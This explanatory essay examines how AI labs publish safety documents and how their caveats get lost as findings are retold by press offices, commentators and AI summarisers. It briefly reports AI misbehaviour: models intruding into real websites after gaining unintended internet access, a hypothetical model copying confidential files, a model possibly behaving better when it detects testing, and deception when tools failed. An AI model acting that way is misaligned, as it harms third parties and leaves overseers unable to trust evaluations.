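# How AI labs disclose safety information while keeping secrets, and why the public misreads it

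## What AI labs publish about safety and who reads it

AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, regularly publish documents about how safe those models are. These companies include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The labs describe how they tested a model, what dangerous abilities they found, which safeguards they added and what they intend to do as models improve. They do not publish everything they know. Some researchers read every page, but most people learn about the contents from news stories, posts or summaries.

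### The kinds of document

A system card is the document a lab publishes with a new model to describe its tests, behaviour and safeguards. The lab's own staff write it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 opens with a summary of the evaluations the company ran before release. The card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, is 232 pages long, according to the blogger kingjinsight. Yet many cards omit basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025). Cards can also contain errors when first published. In the change log of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic admits that it misdescribed which part of a reasoning benchmark it trained the model on.

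A risk report is a periodic document in which a lab argues how much risk its models pose together, and why. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish one every three to six months. The company's own experts draft the report, and colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then give final approval. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, normally receive the report only after that, but they must approve it themselves when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers' models pose anyway.

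Anthropic cuts passages from the public version of its risk reports for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, and promises to disclose that each cut exists. At least 200 employees see the full text. A risk report may also leave out events from the month before publication, and it covers only the threats the lab has chosen to analyse. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) noted that the August 2026 report stopped at 15 July, and found it odd that cyberattacks were not among its core threats. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, welcomes risk reports as a gain in transparency in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but adds that they still rest largely on what the company reports about itself.

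Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and version 3.4 on 8 July, making five versions in under five months, so any claim about what the policy requires needs a version number. The policy's most obvious omission is detail about the tests. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and asks instead for "a strong argument" that the model is safe.

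Labs also publish less formal documents, such as incident reports, which describe something that went wrong. The staff who investigated usually supply the facts, often before they have settled the cause, and they tend to leave out details that would expose a victim or an unrepaired weakness. Labs can also learn the facts late. In one case that thezvi discusses, Anthropic learned only from a retrospective review that one of its evaluations had given models unintended internet access 141,006 times. The results included three intrusions into real websites.

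An executive essay appears under the name of a chief executive or founder, who is generally senior enough to have the final say on it. Because it argues a position, it tends to omit the conditions under which its claims hold, such as the test setting or model version. A staff post is one employee's remark on a blog or social network. Confidentiality duties limit what the employee can say, and the post may reflect only the part of the company where that person works. Anthropic's policy specifies who approves risk reports and amendments to the policy, but not who approves incident reports, essays or posts.

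### What companies disclose, by one count

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an attempt to measure how much AI labs disclose. They use "foundation model" to mean a large general model of the kind behind chat assistants and image generators. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 cover what goes into a model (data, labour and computing power), 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

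Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven filed their own reports; for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the researchers collected the public information themselves. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 cases and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then had a week for a first reply, and the exchanges that followed raised the average score by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average of 40.69 out of 100. A company's score therefore depends a good deal on how much effort it puts into answering, as the researchers note.

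IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. The counts for the indicators most directly related to safety were as follows.

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability evaluations | 12 |
| The risks it considered during development | 9 |
| Security measures against theft of the model | 8 |
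| Thresholds at which it treats a risk as too high | 7 |
| Outside parties it contracts to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Risk evaluations done before release and reported at release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat a risk evaluation | 1 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |

Nearly every company shows what its model can do, then, and fewer than a third show at launch what they found when they looked for danger. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason: capability results help to sell a product, while risk results could help someone to sue over it. They did not test that explanation, though it fits the pattern. They also argue that opacity is largely a matter of choice, since IBM manages to disclose almost everything. I̶BM

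However, the company estimates that its flagship model cost about $10 million to build, and its openness may not carry over to a lab whose test results could help someone make a weapon.

A high score does not show that a company's model is safe or that its disclosures are true. A company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it.

Comparing years requires even more care, because the team rewrote the test between 2024 and 2025. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 test, 55 are new, 36 are adapted from old ones, and only 9 are unchanged. Several became stricter. Participation also fell, from 74 per cent of the contacted companies to 30 per cent, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own web page. Some of the decline certainly reflects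 less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The two averages don't show how much of the 17-point drop came from such changes.

### The chain of readers

Specialists are the first to read the whole document, and even they find it hard to read. The August 2026 risk report ran to 186 pages, and thezvi, who reads such reports regularly, apologised in advance for any errors of interpretation. Journalists draw on the document or on specialists like him, editors add headlines, people share the headlines on social media, and AI systems summarise whatever they find of all this.

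The index's own headline finding, a fall in the average score, has followed much of this path. The paper describes the new indicators at length. The researchers' announcement, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), has the conclusion in its title. The finding then appeared in Stanford's AI Index, a separate and much broader annual report, and from there reached the trade press. In Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), the sentence that gives the two averages doesn't mention that the test had changed.

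*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports the plunge in its headline. The writer mentions the new criteria and advises caution, but only well down the page, so readers who stop at the headline miss both. FoxxeLabs' web summary, *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), goes further. It dates the lower score to 2026 and presents the fall as a "31% drop" that signals a fundamental shift in company behaviour. The percentage is calculated correctly, but it compares scores from two tests that share just nine questions.

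There seems to be no 2026 edition to explain the later date, since Exame still treated the 2025 edition as current in October 2026. But a journal published the 2025 paper in 2026, so citations to Wan and colleagues may now carry either year.

AI-written summaries can enter this chain at any point, since an AI system can read the original as easily as the headline. The index team built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 and had it search for the disclosures of the six companies that had filed no report. On average, per company, it missed relevant information on 8 indicators that the researchers had found, and found information on 13 that the researchers had missed. It also returned material that only looked relevant, and it took an expert to tell the difference. Newer models may well do better. Perhaps the more lasting result is that a team of specialists, looking for specific published facts,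 overlooked a fair number of them.

### Misreading and justified criticism

A misreading is a conclusion that the full published text does not support, so a criticism that the text does support is not a misreading, even if the lab dislikes it. Anthropic's safety framework has drawn both a misreading and a supported criticism.

Before version 3.0, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what competitors did. In the introduction to the current version, the company explains that it now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and that it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. The text therefore supports critics who say that Anthropic weakened its promise. Evaluators for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, made a similar charge against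 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta in July 2026. According to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), they accused the four of "moving the goalposts" and gave no company more than a C+. Anthropic argues that a lone pause would leave the least careful developers to set the pace. That may be a good reason for the change, but the critics have not misread the policy.

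Version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy spells out that the company can pause development whenever it sees fit. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) reports that it added this because readers had pointed out unclear language, and says it had the same freedom under version 3.0. A reader who concluded from version 3.0 that Anthropic could no longer pause development at all would have misread it.

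The same log includes a case that is harder to classify. One threshold referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean that overall progress had doubled or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic meant overall progress. A reader who chose the other meaning misunderstood the company's intention, but the fault lies with the ambiguous drafting.

The definition also doesn't settle suspicions about evidence that outsiders have never seen. The August report somewhat reassured thezvi, but only on the presumption that Anthropic was not silently omitting the worst. Readers cannot confirm or refute that presumption from the published text.

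### Accurate, discreet and brief

A lab that writes about safety has to be accurate, discreet and brief, and each of these makes the others harder. Accurate reports are longer because a test result means little without the conditions under which it holds, and the length drives readers to somebody else's summary.

Withholding information makes it harder for a lab to be accurate. The lab publishes true statements without some of the evidence or context it holds, and readers may draw conclusions that the missing material would have corrected. Anthropic's policy addresses an extreme case. It calls a risk report "significantly redacted" when someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with its conclusions. If such a report also covers a model past a certain capability threshold, the company must bring in an outside reviewer. Withholding information also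 takes up space, because every cut needs a notice and, where possible, a reason.

Short summaries usually leave out the conditions behind a result. Anthropic's Transparency Hub has a short summary table for each model, meant for people who will not open a system card. In the table for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, the entry for benchmarked capabilities gives no results and only refers readers to section 8 of the system card.

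## How a statement changes as it is repeated

A careful statement about an AI model usually comes with several scope conditions, the circumstances under which it holds. In an invented example, a lab writes in a system card that version 2 of its model, in a simulated office with its safeguards off, copied confidential files in 3 of 100 runs. A press officer shortens this to "in testing, the model occasionally copied confidential files" for the announcement. An editor with less room writes "AI model steals confidential files". People pass the headline on, and a month later someone who asks a chatbot about the lab is told that its models steal files.

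Each person in this chain shortened the text in front of them, and nobody lied. The conditions were the easiest thing to cut because the sentence still made sense without them. Readers also can't see from the shortened sentence that a condition is missing. The editor who reads "in testing" would have to go back to the card to learn that it had described a simulated office. Reassuring statements can lose their conditions too. For example, "we found no sign of this in the tests we ran" easily becomes "the model is safe".

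### The five-word limit

*You Get About Five Words*, published in 2019 by the forum writer Raemon, argues that the more people someone needs to act on the same idea, the fewer words they can expect all of them to have read. By Raemon's estimates, two colleagues who talk for three hours every workday, at 100 words a minute, can exchange 4.3 million words in a year. Ten people might read a few of the same books, or about 200,000 words. A hundred people will have several blog posts in common, a thousand will have one, and larger groups will have "about five words."

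Raemon admits at the top of the post that the numbers are "made up and/or sketchily sourced", and asks readers to take the argument seriously but not literally. Only the first figure comes from a calculation.

Later reviewers questioned the number five. One pointed out that the justification weakens through the post until it is basically an assertion. Others offered counterexamples. Members of one religious group of about two million people recite a 245-word creed twice a day and read through an 80,000-word text every year, and Walmart coordinates over two million employees. Raemon answered that the claim concerns what happens by default. Religions and employers put enormous effort into repetition, training and social pressure, and a nuanced message without such effort probably won't spread intact. Raemon has since suggested that the limit comes from working memory, which holds perhaps three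 to seven chunks, but that is still a hypothesis.

The reviewer who complained about the thin justification also noticed that people would be more likely to repeat the number than the warning attached to it. The title includes "about five" but doesn't mention poetry or made-up figures.

So the post is not evidence for five words or any other number. A favourable reviewer found a more practical use for it in writing long texts whose five-word version is an acceptable substitute for the whole. A lab could do the same with a system card by asking which few words people are likely to repeat, and whether those words would mislead someone who read nothing else.

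### The press release

The first people to retell a finding often work for the institution that produced it. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) traced where exaggeration in health news begins. It checked 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, and 668 news stories about the same research, for claims that went beyond the original journal articles.

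They counted three kinds of exaggeration: advice more direct than the scientists had given, causal claims based only on correlations, and conclusions about humans based on work on animals, cells or simulations. They rated causal claims on a seven-point scale, and the wording can change very little between its upper steps. From weakest to strongest, those steps are that drinking wine "is associated with" cancer, is "linked to" it, "might increase" the risk, "can increase" it, and "increases" it.

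| Kind of exaggeration | Releases that contained it | News stories that contained it, after an exaggerated release | News stories that contained it, after an accurate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Humans from non-human studies | 36% | 86% | 10% |

A rough calculation from these figures suggests that 70 to 90 per cent of the exaggerated stories, depending on the kind of exaggeration, followed an exaggerated university press release. Journalists also added some exaggeration themselves.

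The study was observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the stories. Journalists may be tempted to exaggerate the same findings that press officers do. The study also measured exaggeration against the journal articles, although scientists exaggerate in those too. Still, reporters under time pressure take much of their material from releases, so they probably repeat the exaggerations as well.

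Sumner and colleagues found no evidence that caveats reduce news coverage, though press officers may worry that they do. For causal claims, 69 per cent of releases with a caveat got into the news, compared with 51 per cent of those without. Caveats were rare, however, and the difference could be due to chance. Exaggerated releases were about seven percentage points more likely to get coverage in each of the three comparisons, but none of those differences was statistically significant.

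Press offices can evidently improve. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, reported a later decline in one of the three kinds of exaggeration. The decline followed the earlier research, but that doesn't establish that the research caused it.

Like these universities, an AI lab writes the announcement and summary that journalists see first. If the announcement leaves out "with the safeguards off", a reporter is unlikely to find the phrase on page 140 of the system card and add it to the story.

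### From person to person

*The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) reports an experiment in which people passed on information about a risk in conversation. The researchers set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed, and then discussed it with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on. The researchers recorded the conversations and tracked 61 pieces of information through them.

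In a chain presented as typical, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second position and three reached the end, all three distorted. People further down the chain added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. Across all the chains, many pieces were lost at the first two positions, and about one in five was lost at each step after that.

Such losses add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that each retelling has a 70 per cent chance of keeping a given condition. The chance that the condition survives three retellings is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. If the original statement had four conditions, each lost independently, all four would survive only about 1 per cent of the time. For even one condition to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving three retellings, each person would have to keep it about 97 per cent of the time.

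The 0.7 is made up but plausible. If each retelling lost 20 per cent of the information, as the later steps of the triclosan chains did, 51 per cent would survive three retellings. The first handover in the typical chain kept only 43 per cent. However, the experiment doesn't show that conditions disappear faster than other details, because the researchers didn't count conditions separately. They sorted the information by topic and found no significant difference between topics in how long it lasted.

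On the study's fitted curves, about 24 per cent of the negative statements about triclosan were left at the tenth position in the chain, against 11 per cent of the positive ones. People who thought triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring parts, and people who were less worried tended to drop the alarming ones, although the correlation was weak (0.25). People also passed on the overall impression of danger more faithfully than the facts. By the end, people in different chains were talking about quite different things, from breast-feeding to Greenpeace protests, but people within each chain were still influencing each other's sense of the risk.

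If conversations about AI work similarly, worried readers will pass on a lab's warnings and leave out its reassurances, while enthusiasts will do the opposite, even if both groups read the same accurate page.

Lost details were harder to recover in the triclosan experiment than they are online. Only the first person saw the articles, and the researchers shut the computer down before anyone began talking. Someone who reads a claim about a system card online can usually open the card and recover every lost condition at once, in which case the multiplication in the example above would no longer apply.

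### Sharing without reading

*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (Sundar and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts from 2017 to 2020 that contained links. About 75 per cent of the time, people who forwarded a link had not clicked on it first. This was more common with political content at either extreme than with neutral content, and more common among partisans than among politically neutral users.

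Sundar told Penn State, his university, that the result was a big surprise because he had assumed people read and thought about an article before sharing it. He and his colleagues conclude that political material spreads mainly because of its headlines and short previews.

The 75 per cent is a share of forwarded links, not people. Some of the people who forwarded them may have read the article elsewhere, and they did not necessarily misunderstand it. The data are also old and come from a single platform, though the researchers expect similar results on others. For a lab, the finding mainly makes the headline and preview text more important, because much of the audience will miss a condition that appears only in the article.

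### Summaries by AI

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent worldwide, citing the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey of news habits. In the survey, 4 per cent of respondents say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original source, compared with 19 per cent for search engines. The 4 per cent is a share of all respondents, including the many who never ask a chatbot about the news, so it is a poor measure of how often chatbot users check the source. It is easy to mistake for a share of users because The Decoder's list of key points places it beside a figure for active chatbot users.

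*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) tested whether AI summaries keep the limits on a study's claims. It compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific abstracts and articles. It counted a summary as an overgeneralisation if it turned a statement about a specific group into one about a whole category, a past-tense result into a general claim in the present tense, or a description into a recommendation.

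One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The researchers who tested it wrote that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, whether or not they were also taking certain other treatments. They added that it had no effect on body mass index. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B reduced this to the claim that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The model left out the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the time limit, and added the claim that the drug is safe.

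DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26 to 73 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the instruction. Anthropic's Claude models stayed close to the originals. The researchers also compared some of the models with medical experts who had summarised the same articles for other doctors. The models' odds of making a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher. Telling a model to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds compared with a plain request for a summary.

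Peters and Chin-Yee measured the form of a claim but did not check whether it was true. Some of the changes they counted are harmless, such as "was frequent" becoming "is common". All ten models in their study are now old.

In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two chatbots to rate statements such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events", which don't indicate how many people they apply to. Laypeople took these statements to apply more widely, and found them more credible, than most scientists did. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek gave even higher ratings, although the researchers had predicted that laypeople would read the statements most broadly. The public and the chatbots they use can therefore interpret a scientist's statement more broadly than other scientists would.

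A model's interpretation of a document can also depend on which part it is given. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a model judged a paper's main result to be stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The test used one model and one publisher's journals, so it shows only that this can happen. Labs put summaries at the front of very long system cards, and a chatbot given only the summary could overstate the findings in the same way.

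The best evidence on current models comes from a slightly different task. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 questions from newly accepted research papers and asked six leading AI systems, which could not see the papers, whether anyone had already studied those questions. As far as the papers' reviewers could tell, nobody had. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly classed 98 per cent of the questions as unstudied. In its ordinary answers, it said this plainly only 8 per cent of the time, and usually described related work as having already answered most of the question.

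The systems' ordinary answers overstated what the cited papers had established. The answers included 43 claims that a paper came very close to answering the question, and 34 were wrong. When Zyskind had the systems check the papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged the questions more accurately but also had a larger gap between their judgments and their written answers.

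Zyskind then built answers from the yes-or-no judgment and the separate checks, which raised Astra's rate of plain answers from 8 to 95 per cent. Asking models to state their judgment first helped much less. In the earlier study, asking for accuracy backfired. Together, these results suggest that people who want a faithful account of a system card should have the model check specific claims against the text rather than rely on telling it to be careful. The sample was small, though, and other AI models did the labelling.

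The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), produced with the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of AI assistants' answers about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Poor sourcing affected 31 per cent of the answers and major inaccuracies 20 per cent. Gemini did by far the worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*, which reproduces the broadcasters' announcement. The broadcasters also reported some improvement since an earlier BBC round.

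This study of errors in AI chatbots' news answers was soon misreported itself. The Canadian news site Castanet ran the line "AI news wrong half the time" above its story, *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time*. The study found major inaccuracies in 20 per cent of answers. The "nearly half" figure also included answers with bad citations, which can still be right.

*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish readership research organisation repeated the exercise and got similar results. But *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery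 that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots challenged the false stories more often than the search engines did, so someone who hears a wild rumour may be better off asking a chatbot about it than searching for it. However, challenging a false story is a different skill from preserving the conditions on a true statement, and chatbots that are good at challenging false stories may still drop those conditions.

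### One misreading or many

A single wildly wrong post about a system card is poor evidence that the lab wrote the card badly, though staff who see the post may draw that conclusion. Suppose 500 commentators write about the card, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misreading it, independently of the others. On average five will misread it, and the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99.3 per cent.

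With only 50 commentators, the chance of at least one misreading drops to just under 40 per cent. The expected share of readers who are misled is still 1 per cent, assuming that each reader follows one commentator and believes whatever that person writes, and that a commentator's audience size is unrelated to how careful they are.

The actual share of readers misled on a given day can be very different, because it depends on which commentators make the mistake. Suppose the 500 commentators have a million readers between them. If five commentators with 100 readers each get the card wrong, they mislead 500 people, or 0.05 per cent of the audience. If one of the five has 400,000 readers instead, the share is at least 40 per cent.

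Commentators also copy each other. If all 500 work from the same summary, and its writer has a 1 per cent chance of misreading the card, the chance of any misreading is only 1 per cent, but a misreading would reach everyone.

Clear writing is still worth the effort. If the lab cut each commentator's chance of error to 0.1 per cent, the expected share of misled readers would fall to a tenth of what it was, although there would still be a 39 per cent chance that at least one of the 500 misread the card. Since a lab can't prevent all mistaken posts, it would do better to find out how many people believe them.

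### A specimen

In March 2026 FoxxeLabs, whose summary of the Stanford AI Index is discussed above, published a machine-written page on its website titled *Major Safety Issues Found in Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 Following Independent Review*. The page describes a review by METR, which assesses the risks of AI models. METR (2026) examined a report in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misaligned actions, meaning actions that go against what its developers intend. METR published an executive summary of its review, so anyone can compare it with FoxxeLabs' page.

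| | METR's executive summary | FoxxeLabs' page |
|---|---|---|
| Bad behaviour | "low-severity instances" that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught | "three major safety issues" |
| Weeks of public use | No major incidents, which makes METR more confident | Concerns exist "despite" it |
| Overall risk | Catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions is "very low but not negligible" | "catastrophic risks" are "very low but not negligible" |
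| METR's main disagreement | The model may notice when it is being tested, which could weaken the results | Absent |

The three major issues on the page are help with chemical weapons during testing, deception when tools failed, and the potential to undermine safety research. METR's executive summary mentions none of them. That doesn't make them false, since an executive summary leaves a lot out and they may well come from a longer document. But someone who saw only the headline would think METR had found the model dangerous, when METR agreed overall with Anthropic that the risk was low.

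The page does include that agreement, further down, after the alarming list. It repeats the five-word wording exactly but leaves out the condition attached to it. METR was writing about catastrophes to which the model's own misaligned actions contribute substantially, while "catastrophic risks" would also cover a person who deliberately uses the model to build a weapon. Readers could naturally take the phrase in this broader sense, since the page has just mentioned chemical weapons.

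The page reverses the meaning of METR's remark about public use. METR wrote that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model had not already been in use for weeks without major incidents. The page mentions those weeks in a way that makes the concerns sound worse.

The page also leaves out something useful to Anthropic's critics. It keeps a version of METR's view that several of the company's supporting claims were weak without more analysis. But it omits METR's main objection, that a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, so similar misbehaviour could have gone undetected. This is a serious criticism of Anthropic's evidence, and the published text supports it. A reader of the page would be more frightened of the model but wouldn't learn the best reason METR gave for doubting the tests.

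## What readers infer from silence and from motive

Readers also draw conclusions from what a lab leaves out. If a system card covers cyberattacks and biological weapons but doesn't mention deception, some readers will assume the lab never tested for it, and others will assume it did and disliked the result. Economists have shown that, under certain conditions, the only reasonable conclusion from silence is that the result was bad. Readers who can't see the evidence also ask why the lab is speaking, and the same warning about AI can strike them as honesty, advertising or lobbying.

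### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that each box holds from 0 to 100 apples and that the seller has counted them, and the seller cannot lie. If the label gives no number, buyers should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". A label of "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more.

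The same reasoning works for labs. Suppose that labs' safety levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that any lab can prove its own level at no cost. If every lab stayed silent, readers would rate each one at the average, 0.5, so labs above 0.5 would gain by publishing. Once they had published, the silent labs would average 0.25, so those above 0.25 would publish too, then those above 0.125, and so on until only the worst lab had nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling.

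Milgrom (1981) reached a similar result in *Good News and Bad News*, where a salesman can conceal any of several pieces of data about a product but cannot misreport them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best to reveal everything. Milgrom's result requires that communication cost nothing and that the buyer be able to tell when something is missing.

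Grossman asked whether the law needs to force sellers to disclose or only forbid them to lie. His result implies that a ban on lying is enough for products that anyone can check, because buyers who are suspicious of silence push sellers to disclose. If the same were true of AI labs, a reader who found a redaction in a risk report should assume that the missing passage was as damaging as the surrounding text allowed.

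### Labs that cannot speak

Some labs withhold evidence because security, a contract or the law requires it. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) changed the theory to allow for innocent silence. In his model, investors don't know whether a company's manager has any information to disclose, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. The same mathematics applies to labs that have the information but can't release it, as long as readers can't tell which labs those are.

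*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* gives the everyday example of a seller who tests a product with a test that is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces a good result but keeps quiet about a bad one. Buyers can't tell whether silence means a bad result or an inconclusive one, so they rate a bad product somewhat higher than it deserves.

To put numbers on this, keep the qualities evenly spread from 0 to 1 and suppose that a share q of labs cannot disclose, whatever their quality. Call the rating that readers give to silent labs t. A lab that is free to disclose will do so only if its quality is above t. The silent labs are therefore a mixture. A share q of all labs cannot speak, and their average quality is 1/2. A further share (1 − q)t could speak but would lose by it, and their average quality is t/2. Readers who reason correctly rate silent labs at the average of the mixture:

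t = [q × 1/2 + (1 − q)t × t/2] / [q + (1 − q)t]

This simplifies to (1 − q)t² + 2qt − q = 0, and the positive solution is t = √q/(1 + √q). If no lab is constrained, t is 0, as in Grossman's argument. If a tenth of labs are constrained, t is 0.24, and if half are, t is 0.41.

| In every 100 labs | 10 cannot disclose | 50 cannot disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Labs that publish | 68 | 29 |
| Labs that could publish but stay silent | 22 | 21 |
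| Average quality of the labs that choose silence | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Average quality of the labs that cannot disclose | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rating that readers give every silent lab | 0.24 | 0.41 |

Readers' ratings of silent labs are correct on average but wrong for almost every individual lab. Labs that choose silence are rated at about twice their real average quality. Labs that cannot disclose are underrated as a group, and their total loss in ratings equals the concealers' total gain. A good lab with a genuine reason for secrecy is most underrated when few other labs have such a reason. For example, a lab of quality 0.9 that can't publish its evidence is rated 0.41 if half of all labs are in the same position, but only 0.24 if a tenth are.

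A lab with poor results would like readers to think that genuine reasons for silence are common, so readers have little reason to trust an unsupported claim that "we can't discuss that for security reasons." A lab that could prove it was unable to disclose would escape the low rating, because readers would have no reason to think it worse than average and would rate it at 0.5.

Assuming the worst can also be a mistake. Suppose half the labs cannot disclose, and every reader rates silent labs at 0 on a quality scale of 0 to 1. Every lab that is free to publish will then do so, leaving only the labs that can't. The average quality of those labs is 0.5, so silence no longer justifies the readers' suspicion.

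### How real labs differ

Grossman limited his argument to claims that buyers can easily check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. He contrasted these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to check. Explaining the doctor's actual expertise would take years of medical school. A lab's safety is more like the doctor's skill than the diamond's weight. For products that are hard to inspect, Grossman suggested a guarantee. A carmaker that can't prove its cars are well built can promise to pay if they break down, and buyers should distrust a carmaker that offers less than full cover. Such a guarantee wouldn't be much use after an AI catastrophe, because a refund would do little to repair the harm.

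Readers also have trouble noticing what is missing. Anthropic's promise to mark each cut in its risk reports covers passages removed from a finished text, but not tests that nobody wrote up. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights an admission by Anthropic's chief executive that although the company's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

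In the model, a lab's inability to disclose is unrelated to its quality, but in practice the two are probably connected. A lab whose AI model can provide a lot of information about making weapons has more it must keep secret. Labs also write many of their own confidentiality rules, so a lab that expects bad results has a reason to write strict ones.

The model also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as good news. If a lab reports that its AI is an excellent hacker, the public may be alarmed while some investors are impressed, so it's hard to say which result a silent lab would be hiding. Grossman assumed that the seller would never deal with the same buyers again, but labs publish every few months, which helps readers because they can compare old omissions with what came out later.

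Companies evidently don't disclose everything, though the pure theory predicts they would. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the largest 100, 32 per cent acknowledged none. The researchers estimate that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, give or take about eight points. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment. The sample leaves out several leading developers that were not yet listed.

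Under Grossman's rule, readers would give the silent 62 per cent of companies the lowest possible rating for managing AI risk. Saeri and colleagues are more careful, noting that a company may manage a risk without mentioning it, perhaps to protect a competitive advantage, and that another may mention a risk as a formality. When most companies say nothing, one company's silence doesn't distinguish it from the majority. The gap between how often companies mention discrimination and misalignment is more informative, because a developer that lists its AI risks but leaves out misalignment had an obvious place to mention it.

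### Whether people are suspicious enough

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory with a simple game. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for a closer guess, while the player who knew the number earned more for a higher guess. In theory, the first player should reveal every number above 1, and the guesser should take silence to mean 1.

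The players who knew the number revealed high ones and often hid low ones. The guessers treated silence as a bad sign, but not bad enough, so they guessed too high on average. The other players predicted this fairly accurately, so hiding a low number made sense. The guessers were too trusting unless they received repeated feedback on how they had done.

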